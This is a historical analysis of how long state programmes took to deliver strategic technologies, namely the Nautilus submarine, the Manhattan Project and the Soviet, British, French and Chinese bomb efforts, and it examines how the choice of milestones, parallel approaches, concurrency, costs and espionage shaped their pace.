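# How quickly states have developed strategic technologies, and what sets their pace

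## What counts as a state technology programme, and how is its length measured?

Governments have often funded new technologies to become stronger than their rivals. Some projects produced a working result within a few years of the decision to begin, as with the first atomic bomb, the first long-range missiles and the Covid-19 vaccines. Others with similar backing took decades or failed. Historians, intelligence analysts and defence officials often give different lengths for the same project, usually because they measure from or to different events rather than because they disagree about what happened.

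A strategic technology is one that a government expects to change the balance of power between states, even if it later disappoints. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) uses a wider test that is not specifically military. It asks whether a good has important effects on people other than its buyers and sellers, and whether states compete for those effects. Oil passes this test easily, and according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), a technology that cut carbon emissions only in the country using it would pass too. The Covid-19 vaccines fit the wider test better than the narrower one, but leaving them out would weaken any comparison of speeds.

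A programme is state-led when a government sets the goal, pays most of the cost and can stop the work. Private firms may still do most of the building. In a crash programme, finishing early takes priority over cost and ordinary procedure.

The speed of a weapons programme matters to rivals as well as to the government paying for it, which can't use a weapon in a war that has already ended. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans notes that policymakers routinely ask intelligence analysts what would lead a country to try to build nuclear weapons and how quickly it could succeed. Wrong estimates of speed can do great harm, and Hymans argues that exaggerated ones encouraged the Iraq War.

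Beliefs about how quickly a technology can be developed can also start a race. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, consider a government that comes to believe a few years of massive spending would give it AI at human level in every cognitive domain. Reasoning that its rivals could do the same, it might begin at once, even if it was unsure that the science was ready. Forecasters also use the lengths of past programmes to judge new ones, and the comparison fails if one programme is measured from its first proposal and another from its first contract.

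### Four intervals

Five events divide the life of a programme into four intervals. The first is the idea. The second is commitment, when a government gives the programme the money, authority and priority to finish, rather than only paying for a study. The third is first success, the first full test or working example of the technology. The fourth is initial capability, when the first users can operate it in service. The fifth is the arrival of the technology in large numbers.

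What counts as "large numbers" depends on the technology. Fourteen nuclear submarines are a considerable fleet, but fourteen thousand doses of a vaccine would be a small supply, so the length of the last interval means little unless the number is given too.

Analysts rarely measure a programme's length between the same two points. Hymans starts at the decision to pursue the bomb and normally stops at the first successful explosive test, which is close to the interval from commitment to first success. CSIS, a Washington research institute, measures "cycle time" for the Pentagon's costliest programmes from programme initiation to initial operational capability. Tate (2016), in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, uses the same term for the time from identifying a need to fielding a working system. The two definitions could therefore give quite different cycle times for the same aircraft, even if everyone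 agreed on the dates.

### The example of the Nautilus

USS *Nautilus* was the first nuclear-powered submarine. Diesel submarines of the late 1940s could keep up a high speed underwater for about an hour before their batteries ran down. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay down and keep moving.

The idea of a nuclear-powered submarine dates from the first months after news of nuclear fission reached the United States. In March 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told a meeting at the Navy Department that a chain reaction might be possible. According to *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), most of the Navy people there thought about a weapon, but Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory was already thinking about a submarine engine. His superior could find only $1,500 for him.

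Nine years passed before the Navy had a proper organisation for the work. On 4 August 1948 its Bureau of Ships announced a nuclear power branch under Captain Hyman Rickover. He soon also ran the matching office in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled reactors by law. On 19 August 1949 the Chief of Naval Operations approved a formal requirement for a submarine reactor plant. President Truman signed the act authorising the submarine on 8 August 1950 and laid the keel on 14 June 1952.

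Some accounts put the authorisation in 1951. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *History of USS NAUTILUS (SSN 571)* gives July, eleven months after Truman signed the act. The most likely explanation is that the act covered the shipbuilding programme for fiscal year 1952, which began in July 1951. If so, the submarine was authorised in 1950 and funded in 1951.

The programme's end date is just as open to interpretation. A prototype of the propulsion plant, built on land in the Idaho desert, produced power on 31 May 1953. The ship's hull was launched on 21 January 1954. The Navy commissioned the ship on 30 September 1954, three months before its reactor first ran, and according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nautilus IV (SSN-571)* it then stayed at the dockside for more construction and testing. It got under way on nuclear power on 17 January 1955, and the Navy took possession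 on 22 April.

Counting from calendar month to calendar month gives these lengths:

| Start of the clock | Prototype on land produces power, May 1953 | Launch, January 1954 | First voyage under nuclear power, January 1955 | Navy takes possession, April 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunn's idea, March 1939 | 14 years 2 months | 14 years 10 months | 15 years 10 months | 16 years 1 month |
| Nuclear power branch, August 1948 | 4 years 9 months | 5 years 5 months | 6 years 5 months | 6 years 8 months |
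| Formal requirement, August 1949 | 3 years 9 months | 4 years 5 months | 5 years 5 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Truman signs the act, August 1950 | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 5 months | 4 years 5 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Authorisation as often dated, July 1951 | 1 year 10 months | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Keel-laying, June 1952 | 11 months | 1 year 7 months | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 10 months |

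Depending on the start and end points chosen, the Nautilus programme lasted anywhere from eleven months to sixteen years, and writers have used many different figures. The U.S. Naval Institute (1970) gave three: five and a half years from the start of work on the prototype, 31 months from the keel-laying, and 19 months from the prototype's first power. *Ships Underseas*, a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, counted from 1949 and said the dream "took only five years" to realise. The U.S. Navy dates Rickover's part from 1946, six years before Truman laid the keel.

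Some of these milestones are worse measures than others. The keel-laying date is nearly arbitrary. Hewlett and Duncan point out that the yard could move a finished hull section onto the building ways whenever it suited, and that Rickover saw the ceremony as a chance to win support for nuclear propulsion. The ship was launched and commissioned before its reactor had run.

By the definitions above, commitment came in August 1950. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the first funding, in the Atomic Energy Commission's budget for fiscal year 1949, at about $500,000. That was enough for a study, whereas the prototype and the ship eventually cost about $178 million on Hewlett and Duncan's figures. Even after the 1949 requirement, Rickover still had to compete with other submarine projects for funds.

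One objection to the 1950 date is that an authorisation by itself proves little. The same shipbuilding programme included a submarine with a "closed-cycle" engine, which carries its own supply of oxygen, and the Navy never built it. In the nuclear case, though, construction at the Idaho site began the same year, so spending backed the authorisation.

First success then falls in January 1955 and initial capability in April. Someone interested only in the engine could reasonably date first success to May 1953. Commitment came eleven years and five months after the idea, and first success came four years and five months after commitment. Initial capability followed only three months later, an unusually short gap, because the first working example was itself a warship. One Navy board had approved the ship merely as a test vehicle in March 1950, but a more senior board put the torpedo tubes back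 the following month.

Building a large fleet took longer. The second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, entered service in March 1957. Hewlett and Duncan list fourteen nuclear submarines in commission by the end of 1960, and the U.S. Naval Institute counted 74 at sea by 1967.

### Serial steps, parallel approaches and concurrency

A serial step is one that cannot start until another ends and that extra money does little to shorten. Levin and Maas cite the saying that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. The *Nautilus* project included such steps. Engineers could not learn how well the fuel withstood radiation until samples had spent time inside a working reactor. When the Idaho plant first ran, its operators raised the power five per cent at a time and analysed the results before going higher.

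Parallel approaches are different solutions to the same problem, pursued at the same time so that the programme can continue if one fails. Rickover had Westinghouse develop a reactor cooled by water and General Electric one cooled by liquid sodium, each with its own prototype and submarine. The water-cooled reactor was ready first and went into *Nautilus*. The sodium reactor went into *Seawolf*, and the Navy later replaced it with a water-cooled one. Developing the sodium reactor was expensive insurance against failure and did not make the *Nautilus* reactor ready any sooner. By Hewlett and Duncan's figures, the Atomic Energy Commission spent about $44 million building the two water-cooled plants, one on land and one in a submarine, and about $46 million building the two sodium-cooled ones.

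Concurrency means overlapping stages that normally follow one another. The Navy's ship designers wanted to finish each stage before starting the next, with four months for running the prototype, twelve for designing the ship around it and thirty-six for building the ship. That schedule would have ended in September 1957, counting from the prototype's first power in May 1953. *Nautilus* sailed in January 1955, two years and eight months earlier, because Rickover had the ship designed and largely under construction before the prototype had been shown to work. The U.S. Naval Institute put the saving at two years.

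A forecast from 1948 shows the same effect. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that a test reactor for submarines might be possible in five years, a shipboard reactor in ten and nuclear-powered combat ships in fifteen. The Idaho test reactor ran in 1953, as he had estimated. The warship came about eight years earlier than he had forecast, because the stages overlapped and he had assumed that each would wait for the one before. Overlapping them was risky. If the reactor had run into a problem with the physics, the Navy would have had an expensive hull and nothing to drive it.

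### Inherited work

Measuring a programme's length from the state's commitment leaves out the work that scientists and factories had already done. Levin and Maas illustrate this with the atomic bomb. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems the engineers should be solving.

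*Nautilus* relied heavily on earlier work. The Naval Submarine League notes that Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, ten years and four months before the Idaho reactor achieved its own. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, had spent $2.5 billion on laboratories, production plants and reactors, about fourteen times the combined cost of *Nautilus* and its prototype. It left behind a way of making the enriched uranium that the submarine needed for fuel, and people who understood reactors. Rickover and a small party of Navy officers and civilians went to the project's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 to learn from them. Most of the $2.5 billion went on producing material for bombs, so the whole sum should not be counted as part of the submarine's cost, but it is hard to imagine the Navy getting from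 commitment to first success in under five years without the Manhattan Project.

The programme also inherited industrial capacity, which is easier to overlook. Electric Boat, the Connecticut yard that built *Nautilus*, had delivered 64 submarines to the Navy during the Second World War. The reactor produced steam at a lower pressure than modern turbines used, so manufacturers went back to requirements some twenty years old and improved on them with newer materials. Rickover also kept a conventional hull form to avoid solving two sets of problems at once. The programme had to create other things for itself. The reactor core needed zirconium, a metal that absorbs few neutrons, and Rickover had to rush it into large-scale production.

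The date of commitment is a better starting point than an earlier one. Counting from 1939, for example, would add the war years to the nuclear submarine's development time, though the Army ran the nuclear work in those years and largely shut the Navy out. But the date of commitment should be listed alongside the settled science, trained people, materials and factories the programme already had, because a government without these may need far longer even if it commits just as firmly. Having these resources does not guarantee speed. Hymans observes that most of the countries that set out to build nuclear weapons after 1970 already had years of experience with a research reactor. Yet on average, even those that succeeded took longer than the pioneers.

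## How did the United States build an atomic bomb in three years?

The United States was the first of those pioneers, and its Manhattan Project has become the standard example of what a determined government can do. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, noted that somebody called for a new one almost every week, for everything from cancer to nutritional supplements. The familiar figure of three years is about right if counted from when the government committed to building a bomb. For an even longer period before that, the government knew that a bomb might be possible and did little about it.

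### The slow start

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the news became public the following month. Three leading physicists then independently realised, all within about a week, that fission might sustain a chain reaction (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and saw what they could mean in war. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who received the letter in October 1939 and set up a small Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist.

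Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. British scientists moved faster. In 1941 their MAUD committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, sent its report to the United States and heard nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew over to find out why and discovered that Briggs had filed the report without showing it to his own scientists. Oliphant took the results to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, and both men pressed Washington to act. The British work also corrected the American programme, which for two years had not considered the one approach to a uranium bomb that would work. Britain could not exploit its lead because it lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

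Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval to build a bomb in January 1942 and final approval in December 1942 (Stine 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). Ord counts from September 1942, when Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge and the project gained AA-1 priority, a top claim on scarce wartime supplies. September is the best date for commitment, since Groves then had the authority and priority to finish, and the December approval confirmed a course he was already following. Counting from January would make the programme eight months longer, and counting from December would make it three months shorter.

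| Event | Date | Time since fission became public |
|---|---|---|
| Fission becomes public | January 1939 | – |
| Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee | October 1939 | 9 months |
| Roosevelt gives tentative approval | January 1942 | 3 years |
| Groves takes charge (commitment) | September 1942 | 3 years 8 months |
| First chain reaction; Roosevelt gives final approval | December 1942 | 3 years 11 months |
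| Los Alamos laboratory reorganises | July 1944 | 5 years 6 months |
| First test (first success) | July 1945 | 6 years 6 months |
| First use in war (initial capability) | August 1945 | 6 years 7 months |

The United States tested an atomic bomb two years and ten months after committing to build one. The same stage took four years and five months for *Nautilus*. The bomb reached initial capability three weeks after the test. Getting from the idea to the commitment had taken three years and eight months, ten months longer than building and testing the bomb.

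Spending rose abruptly once the United States committed to building the bomb. By Ord's figures, the programme spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, more than a hundred times as much.

An earlier commitment would probably have produced a bomb sooner, but not by the full three years. Plutonium, an artificial element that offered a second route to a bomb, was unknown in 1939, and a team at Berkeley isolated it only in early 1941. Scientists also identified several ways of separating uranium in this period. Groves inherited all of these results. However, the time the MAUD report spent in Briggs's files was wasted.

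### Building before knowing

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is chemically identical. Sorting the two, a process called isotope separation, therefore takes an enormous amount of work. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor, but chemists can then extract it much more easily. In 1942 nobody had produced a useful amount of either material or knew which method would work first.

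The project's leaders dealt with this by pursuing several methods at once. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a spring 1942 letter from James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the programme, to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research. Conant wrote that five methods of making the material looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could easily put one of them six months or a year behind another. He warned that dropping some of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

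In October 1942, Groves said that if one method was good and another was promising, the Manhattan Project should build both, because time mattered more than money. The project went ahead with two ways of separating uranium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and with reactors to make plutonium. It even paid for plants to make heavy water, which can also be used to run a reactor, in case the graphite in the main reactors proved unsuitable. According to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), it never used that heavy water on a large scale during the war.

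The project also saved time through concurrency, as Rickover later did with *Nautilus*. Manufacturers normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before building a large one. By November 1942, a month before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction, the project's leaders had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production. Groves later wrote that he and his colleagues always assumed success long before they had any real basis for it, because there was no other way to shorten the schedule.

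Groves made these decisions with very little information. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for each bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him it was correct within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He could not size a factory properly from such an estimate, but waiting for a better one would have delayed construction, so he went ahead.

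DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, took the overlap furthest. Its engineers designed and built the plant while others were still developing its components and working out the science behind them. DuPont designed and ran a smaller trial plant at Oak Ridge alongside the full-size works and did not wait for its results. According to the official history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, eliminating the pilot stage led to repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting once the production plants began trial runs. Much of the testing that a pilot plant would have allowed had to be done later, on full-size equipment.

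Wartime factories filled military orders by priority, so even a well-funded contractor could wait months for materials. The AA-1 rating moved the project's orders towards the front of the queue.

Groves also had unusually wide authority. He and Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, were among the few people who could see the whole project, and Lenfle considers this kind of powerful central management indispensable. Somebody had to compare the competing methods and move money and people between them without needing permission from each method's supporters.

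### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb were in trouble. The two uranium plants were behind schedule, and neither method had reached the enrichment that a bomb needed. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into the gun type, a relatively simple bomb design that its scientists expected to work with either material. In April the laboratory received its first plutonium from the trial reactor at Oak Ridge. Measurements suggested that the gun type would not work with plutonium, and by July the scientists were sure.

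This step had to wait, because Los Alamos could not measure how reactor-made plutonium behaved until a reactor had made some. Los Alamos therefore learned of the problem when the Hanford works, which cost $390 million, were already well advanced.

The project recovered because it already had a backup. Since 1943 a small group at Los Alamos had been working on implosion, a second and much harder design. In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. In a letter to Groves on 18 July, he proposed to stop work on the plutonium gun, but in a way that would let the laboratory restart it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month.

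Some scientists doubted that implosion was possible. The laboratory again tried several solutions to each problem, fixed the design at the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July, almost exactly a year after the reorganisation. Ord thinks that implosion would probably not have been ready in time without the expertise of John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that the project's leaders might have abandoned the plutonium route, which eventually succeeded, if they had understood its difficulty from the start.

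Groves rescued the uranium route in much the same way. In June 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out that the Navy had been developing another separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected because it could not enrich uranium far enough. But it could still supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, and production began in early 1945. The project's leaders had treated the separation methods as competing alternatives, but now ran them in sequence. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium bomb.

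Lenfle contrasts these events with the view of earlier writers on parallel approaches, who mostly imagined a manager starting with fixed options and later choosing the best. In 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project moved people between options, added one they had previously rejected and combined competing ones. How far they could do this depended on the technology. The separation plants all produced uranium, at different levels of enrichment, so one plant's output could feed the next. The uranium and plutonium routes had no such connection, and the project had to carry both through to the end.

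### What later managers would have done

*Project Management in Extreme Situations*, a book chapter on the Manhattan Project, rejects the common view that modern project management originated there. The textbook approach begins with a defined goal, a budget and a deadline, then moves through phases that each end with a formal review. Lenfle and Loch, in *Lost Roots*, trace its dominance to Robert McNamara's reforms at the Pentagon in the 1960s.

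Groves had a fixed goal, to build the bomb before the war ended, but no reliable plan for reaching it. A scientific meeting at Berkeley in July 1942 produced a tentative construction programme, but he soon found its target dates wholly unrealistic. A phased review would have stopped Hanford in November 1942, because nobody had yet shown that a reactor could work. In 1943 an auditor might well have cancelled the implosion group as a duplicate. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* quotes Lenfle and Loch as saying that experienced project managers react with distaste when told the real story in seminars.

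However, the case doesn't prove that the textbooks are wrong. Lenfle studied a single project, which is famous because it succeeded. A programme that built its factories before proving the process, and then found it didn't work, would look like a scandal. The Manhattan Project does show that a state can finish very quickly while breaking most of the rules of phased management, if it accepts a real chance of wasting the money.

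### Where the money went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the project's spending at each site through the end of 1945. Wellerstein adds how much of each sum went to plant, which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs rather than operations.

| Site or activity | Cost, millions of dollars at the time | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 512 | 27% | 89% |
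| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Headquarters and central utilities, Oak Ridge | 156 | 8% | 65% |
| Laboratories and trial reactor, Oak Ridge | 27 | 1% | 44% |
| Plutonium works, Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
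| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the budget to isotope separation. The three separation plants account for 53 per cent of the Brookings total, or 61 per cent with the headquarters and utilities that mainly served them. Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, accounts for only 4 per cent. Wellerstein concludes that building the bomb was more a matter of industrial production than of scientific research.

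Estimates of the project's total cost vary with the period they cover. Ord counts $1.83 billion to the end of August 1945, including $76 million for the bombers and their crews. Stine's figure of $2.2 billion covers 1942 to 1946. The $2.5 billion figure in histories of the nuclear submarine probably covers an even longer period.

The workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, about one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were poor and many workers soon left, so about 500,000 people worked on the project in total. Together they worked about 220,000 person-years, an average of just over five months each.

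### How heavy was the burden?

Sources disagree about the share of the American economy that the project used at its peak. Ord gives two figures in the same work, about 0.05 per cent of GDP in one passage and about 0.4 per cent, eight times as much, in another. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* and Stine both use 0.4 per cent.

The larger figure is correct. According to Ord's own data, 51 per cent of the $1.83 billion, or about $0.93 billion, was spent in 1944. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a table of official statistics, gives American GDP that year as $224.4 billion, so the project's share was 0.42 per cent, or about one part in 240. A two-thousandth of GDP would have been $112 million, which the project spent roughly every six weeks in 1944. The smaller figure may come from comparing a single month's spending at the peak with a whole year's GDP, although Ord does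 not explain it.

In total, the project cost about 0.8 per cent of one year's GDP. That was a lot for a single weapon but a small part of what the war cost. Ord calculates that it equalled nine days of American war spending, and the country spent about three times as much on tanks. According to Stine, the project took about 1 per cent of federal spending in its peak year.

Wellerstein cites electricity records suggesting that Oak Ridge consumed about 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, far less than the popular figure of one-seventh. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* traces the one-seventh figure to the autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, and finds it improbable.

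### Was most of the cost the price of speed?

Any country that wants bombs must build plants to make the fissile material, so the 73 per cent of spending that went on plant does not show whether a government in less of a hurry could have had the bomb for a fraction of the money. A better test is what a patient government could have left out.

The United States could have chosen one material and tried the other only if the first failed. Choosing uranium would have saved about $440 million, or 23 per cent of the total, by leaving out the plutonium works, the Oak Ridge laboratories and the heavy-water plants. Choosing plutonium would have saved about $1 billion, or 53 per cent, by leaving out the three uranium plants. On the accounts alone, speed therefore explains most of the cost only if a government with more time would have chosen plutonium first.

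Pursuing both routes saved very little time. The first bomb, tested in July 1945, used plutonium, so the uranium plants did not speed it up. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later, so either route alone would have given it a weapon that August. But nobody could have known this in 1942, and in the summer of 1944 both routes looked as if they might fail. The extra spending gave the project a much better chance of meeting its deadline, and without a deadline the government would have had far less reason to pay for both.

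The claim is stronger if patience also means doing more research first. Ord points out that the project tried to separate uranium with centrifuges but dropped them after running into practical difficulties. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, all based on existing engineering, and these were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. A government with several years to spare might have found this out before spending a billion dollars on separation plants. It could also have built smaller plants and waited longer for them to produce enough material. Compared with such a programme, most of the project's cost was probably spent on speed, though no one can give an exact figure.

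The project exceeded its cost estimates as much because planners knew too little about the work as because they rushed. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt to expect $400 million, which he called "a serious figure". The project eventually cost about five times Bush's figure.

### What the war supplied

A peacetime government can afford to spend 0.4 per cent of GDP on one programme. According to Stine's figures, the Apollo Moon programme reached that share in the 1960s. But the war freed the government from having to justify the spending. Bush argued that defending the project before an appropriations committee would ruin its secrecy, and the early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion. The War Department turned away members of Congress who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional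 leaders gave what Stine describes as essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. The project cost five times its estimate, and a peacetime legislature would probably have held hearings on such an overrun.

The war also gave the project skilled people whom money alone could not have supplied. Ord notes that scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the cost, but that there were few top scientists and no country could train many more in six years. The United States had a large network of well-funded universities, and Hitler had driven many of Europe's best Jewish physicists abroad. The United States also had companies such as DuPont, Union Carbide and Westinghouse, whose engineers it could direct to the work. Before the war, according to University of Washington's *Big Science*, American scientists outside agriculture and medicine had received virtually no public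 money.

Fear of a German bomb gave scientists a reason to leave their careers and officials a reason to accept waste, even though the German project never came close to producing a weapon. The fear was also specific enough to give everyone the same goal.

Lenfle does not think the wartime setting limits his findings, since managers in any period may face problems they cannot foresee and may try several solutions at once. That argument is fair for the project's methods but does not necessarily extend to its speed, about which Lenfle later became more cautious. In *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, he and Loch accept that the same methods might not repeat some of the successes of the 1940s and 1950s, because managers then had fewer interested parties to satisfy. Groves answered to a handful of people, all of whom wanted the bomb as soon as possible.

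## Did the countries that followed go faster?

No country has built an atomic bomb faster than the United States did, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The next four countries to succeed all took longer, even though they knew that a bomb would work and roughly how the Americans had made one. The table gives Hymans's count of whole years from decision to first test, and the same interval in months where the dates allow.

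| Country | Decision | First test | Hymans's figure | Interval to the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years | 2 years 10 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 6 years | 5 years 9 months |
| France | 1954 | February 1960 | 6 years | 5 to 6 years |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years | 9 years 9 months |

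The British starting date is debatable. A chronology by London Bubble (2018), a theatre company, records that Prime Minister Clement Attlee set up a committee in August 1945 to study whether Britain could build a bomb independently. Ministers did not approve building a bomb until January 1947. Hymans dates the start to 1946.

### Proof and published reports

Ord argues that one of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Before 1945 a government could not tell whether the work would take years or decades. Ord compares the decision to pursue a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a large enough bid wins anything. After Hiroshima, a government that spent enough could expect to get a bomb.

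This knowledge mainly shortens the wait before a state commits, which the table leaves out. The United States took more than three and a half years to commit after the news of fission. Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

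Before Hiroshima, good written evidence had not had the same effect on the Soviet Union. A Soviet spy in London passed on the findings of Britain's MAUD committee in the autumn of 1941, but nobody in Moscow acted on them. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but Holloway thinks it still employed no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. Hiroshima proved to Stalin that the bomb worked, but it also meant that he had a rival who had used one, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

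The American government also published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves commissioned it to draw a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, but not implosion. Ord thinks it would have helped many countries greatly, but that the Soviet Union learned little from it because Soviet spies had already supplied most of the information. The first printing did, however, mention a problem with running reactors that the editors had meant to leave out. They deleted the sentence from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line realised that the problem was important.

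### What Soviet spies saved

Ord cites one Soviet estimate that the spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages. In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Soviet physicists had not thought of plutonium, and had believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not make.

Even more usefully, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, told the Soviets about the problem with plutonium that had forced the laboratory to reorganise that year. According to Holloway, this was entirely new to the Soviet scientists. They could plan around the problem years before they had any plutonium of their own. Their first bomb copied the American plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov,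 the project's scientific director, chose that design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Historians disagree about how much time this saved. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. The historian Richard Rhodes, one of Ord's main sources, favours two years, chiefly because the Soviet Union learned about plutonium in 1943 rather than August 1945. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's view that the secrets saved "months or even years", and he has elsewhere suggested two to three years. Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubted that they saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously rechecked what they received. He accepted, however, that the secrets removed a lot of uncertainty.

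Rhodes probably gives the early date too much weight. Before August 1945 the Soviet project had so few people and so little uranium that it could do little about plutonium except plan. But checking someone else's design is normally quicker than inventing one, so the spies probably saved some time. If they saved one to two years, the Soviet Union would have needed five to six years without them, about as long as Britain and France took.

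### Uranium and factories

The Soviet bomb project also needed uranium, which spies could not supply. Gordin writes that a trust run by Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its own. A Soviet team searching Germany that year found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought brought forward the first experimental reactor by a year. American troops had already removed ten times as much from territory that was about to pass to Soviet control. Kurchatov's estimate of a year roughly matches the lower estimates of the time saved by all the espionage, although getting the reactor a year earlier did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year.

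Most of the uranium eventually came from mines in Eastern Europe. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in 1951, two years after the first test. That was nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. About 200,000 of them were mining in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. At least another 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and production plants.

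The date of the first reactor shows where the Soviet project fell behind:

| | Commitment to first reactor | First reactor to first bomb test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 months | 31 months | 34 months |
| Soviet Union | 16 months | 32 months | 48 months |

Nearly all of the difference between the American and Soviet timelines comes before the first reactor. Fermi's group in Chicago was almost ready when Groves took over, while Kurchatov still had to find uranium. The two countries then took almost the same time to get from the first reactor to a bomb, even though the Soviet Union was copying the American design. Soviet production troubles probably used up whatever time the copying saved. The first production reactor had to close for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, although Kurchatov's original target was 1947.

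Groves had expected this kind of trouble. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet Union down but failed to allow for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of a hungry population's needs and to take factories from occupied countries.

Britain is a cleaner test of how much knowledge speeds development, because it knew a lot but had much less power to requisition. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the American design first-hand. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear information, so Britain had to build its own reactors and plutonium works in a peacetime economy that was short of money. It took twice as long as the United States. France took about as long as Britain, though it had neither Britain's inside experience nor a spy network like the Soviet Union's. But the start date used for France is late, because a five-year plan approved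 in 1952 had already provided for reactors that could make plutonium.

These cases suggest that knowing how to make a bomb was a small part of the work. Los Alamos accounted for so little of the Manhattan Project's spending that a country given all the laboratory's results for free would still have had to pay for most of the project's other work.

### China with and without Soviet help

Mao Zedong authorised a Chinese bomb in January 1955, after the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and again over Taiwan. China was far poorer than the other four countries and had almost no nuclear industry. It did have some able scientists, including Qian Sanqiang, who had spent over a decade in Paris with the leading French nuclear physicists.

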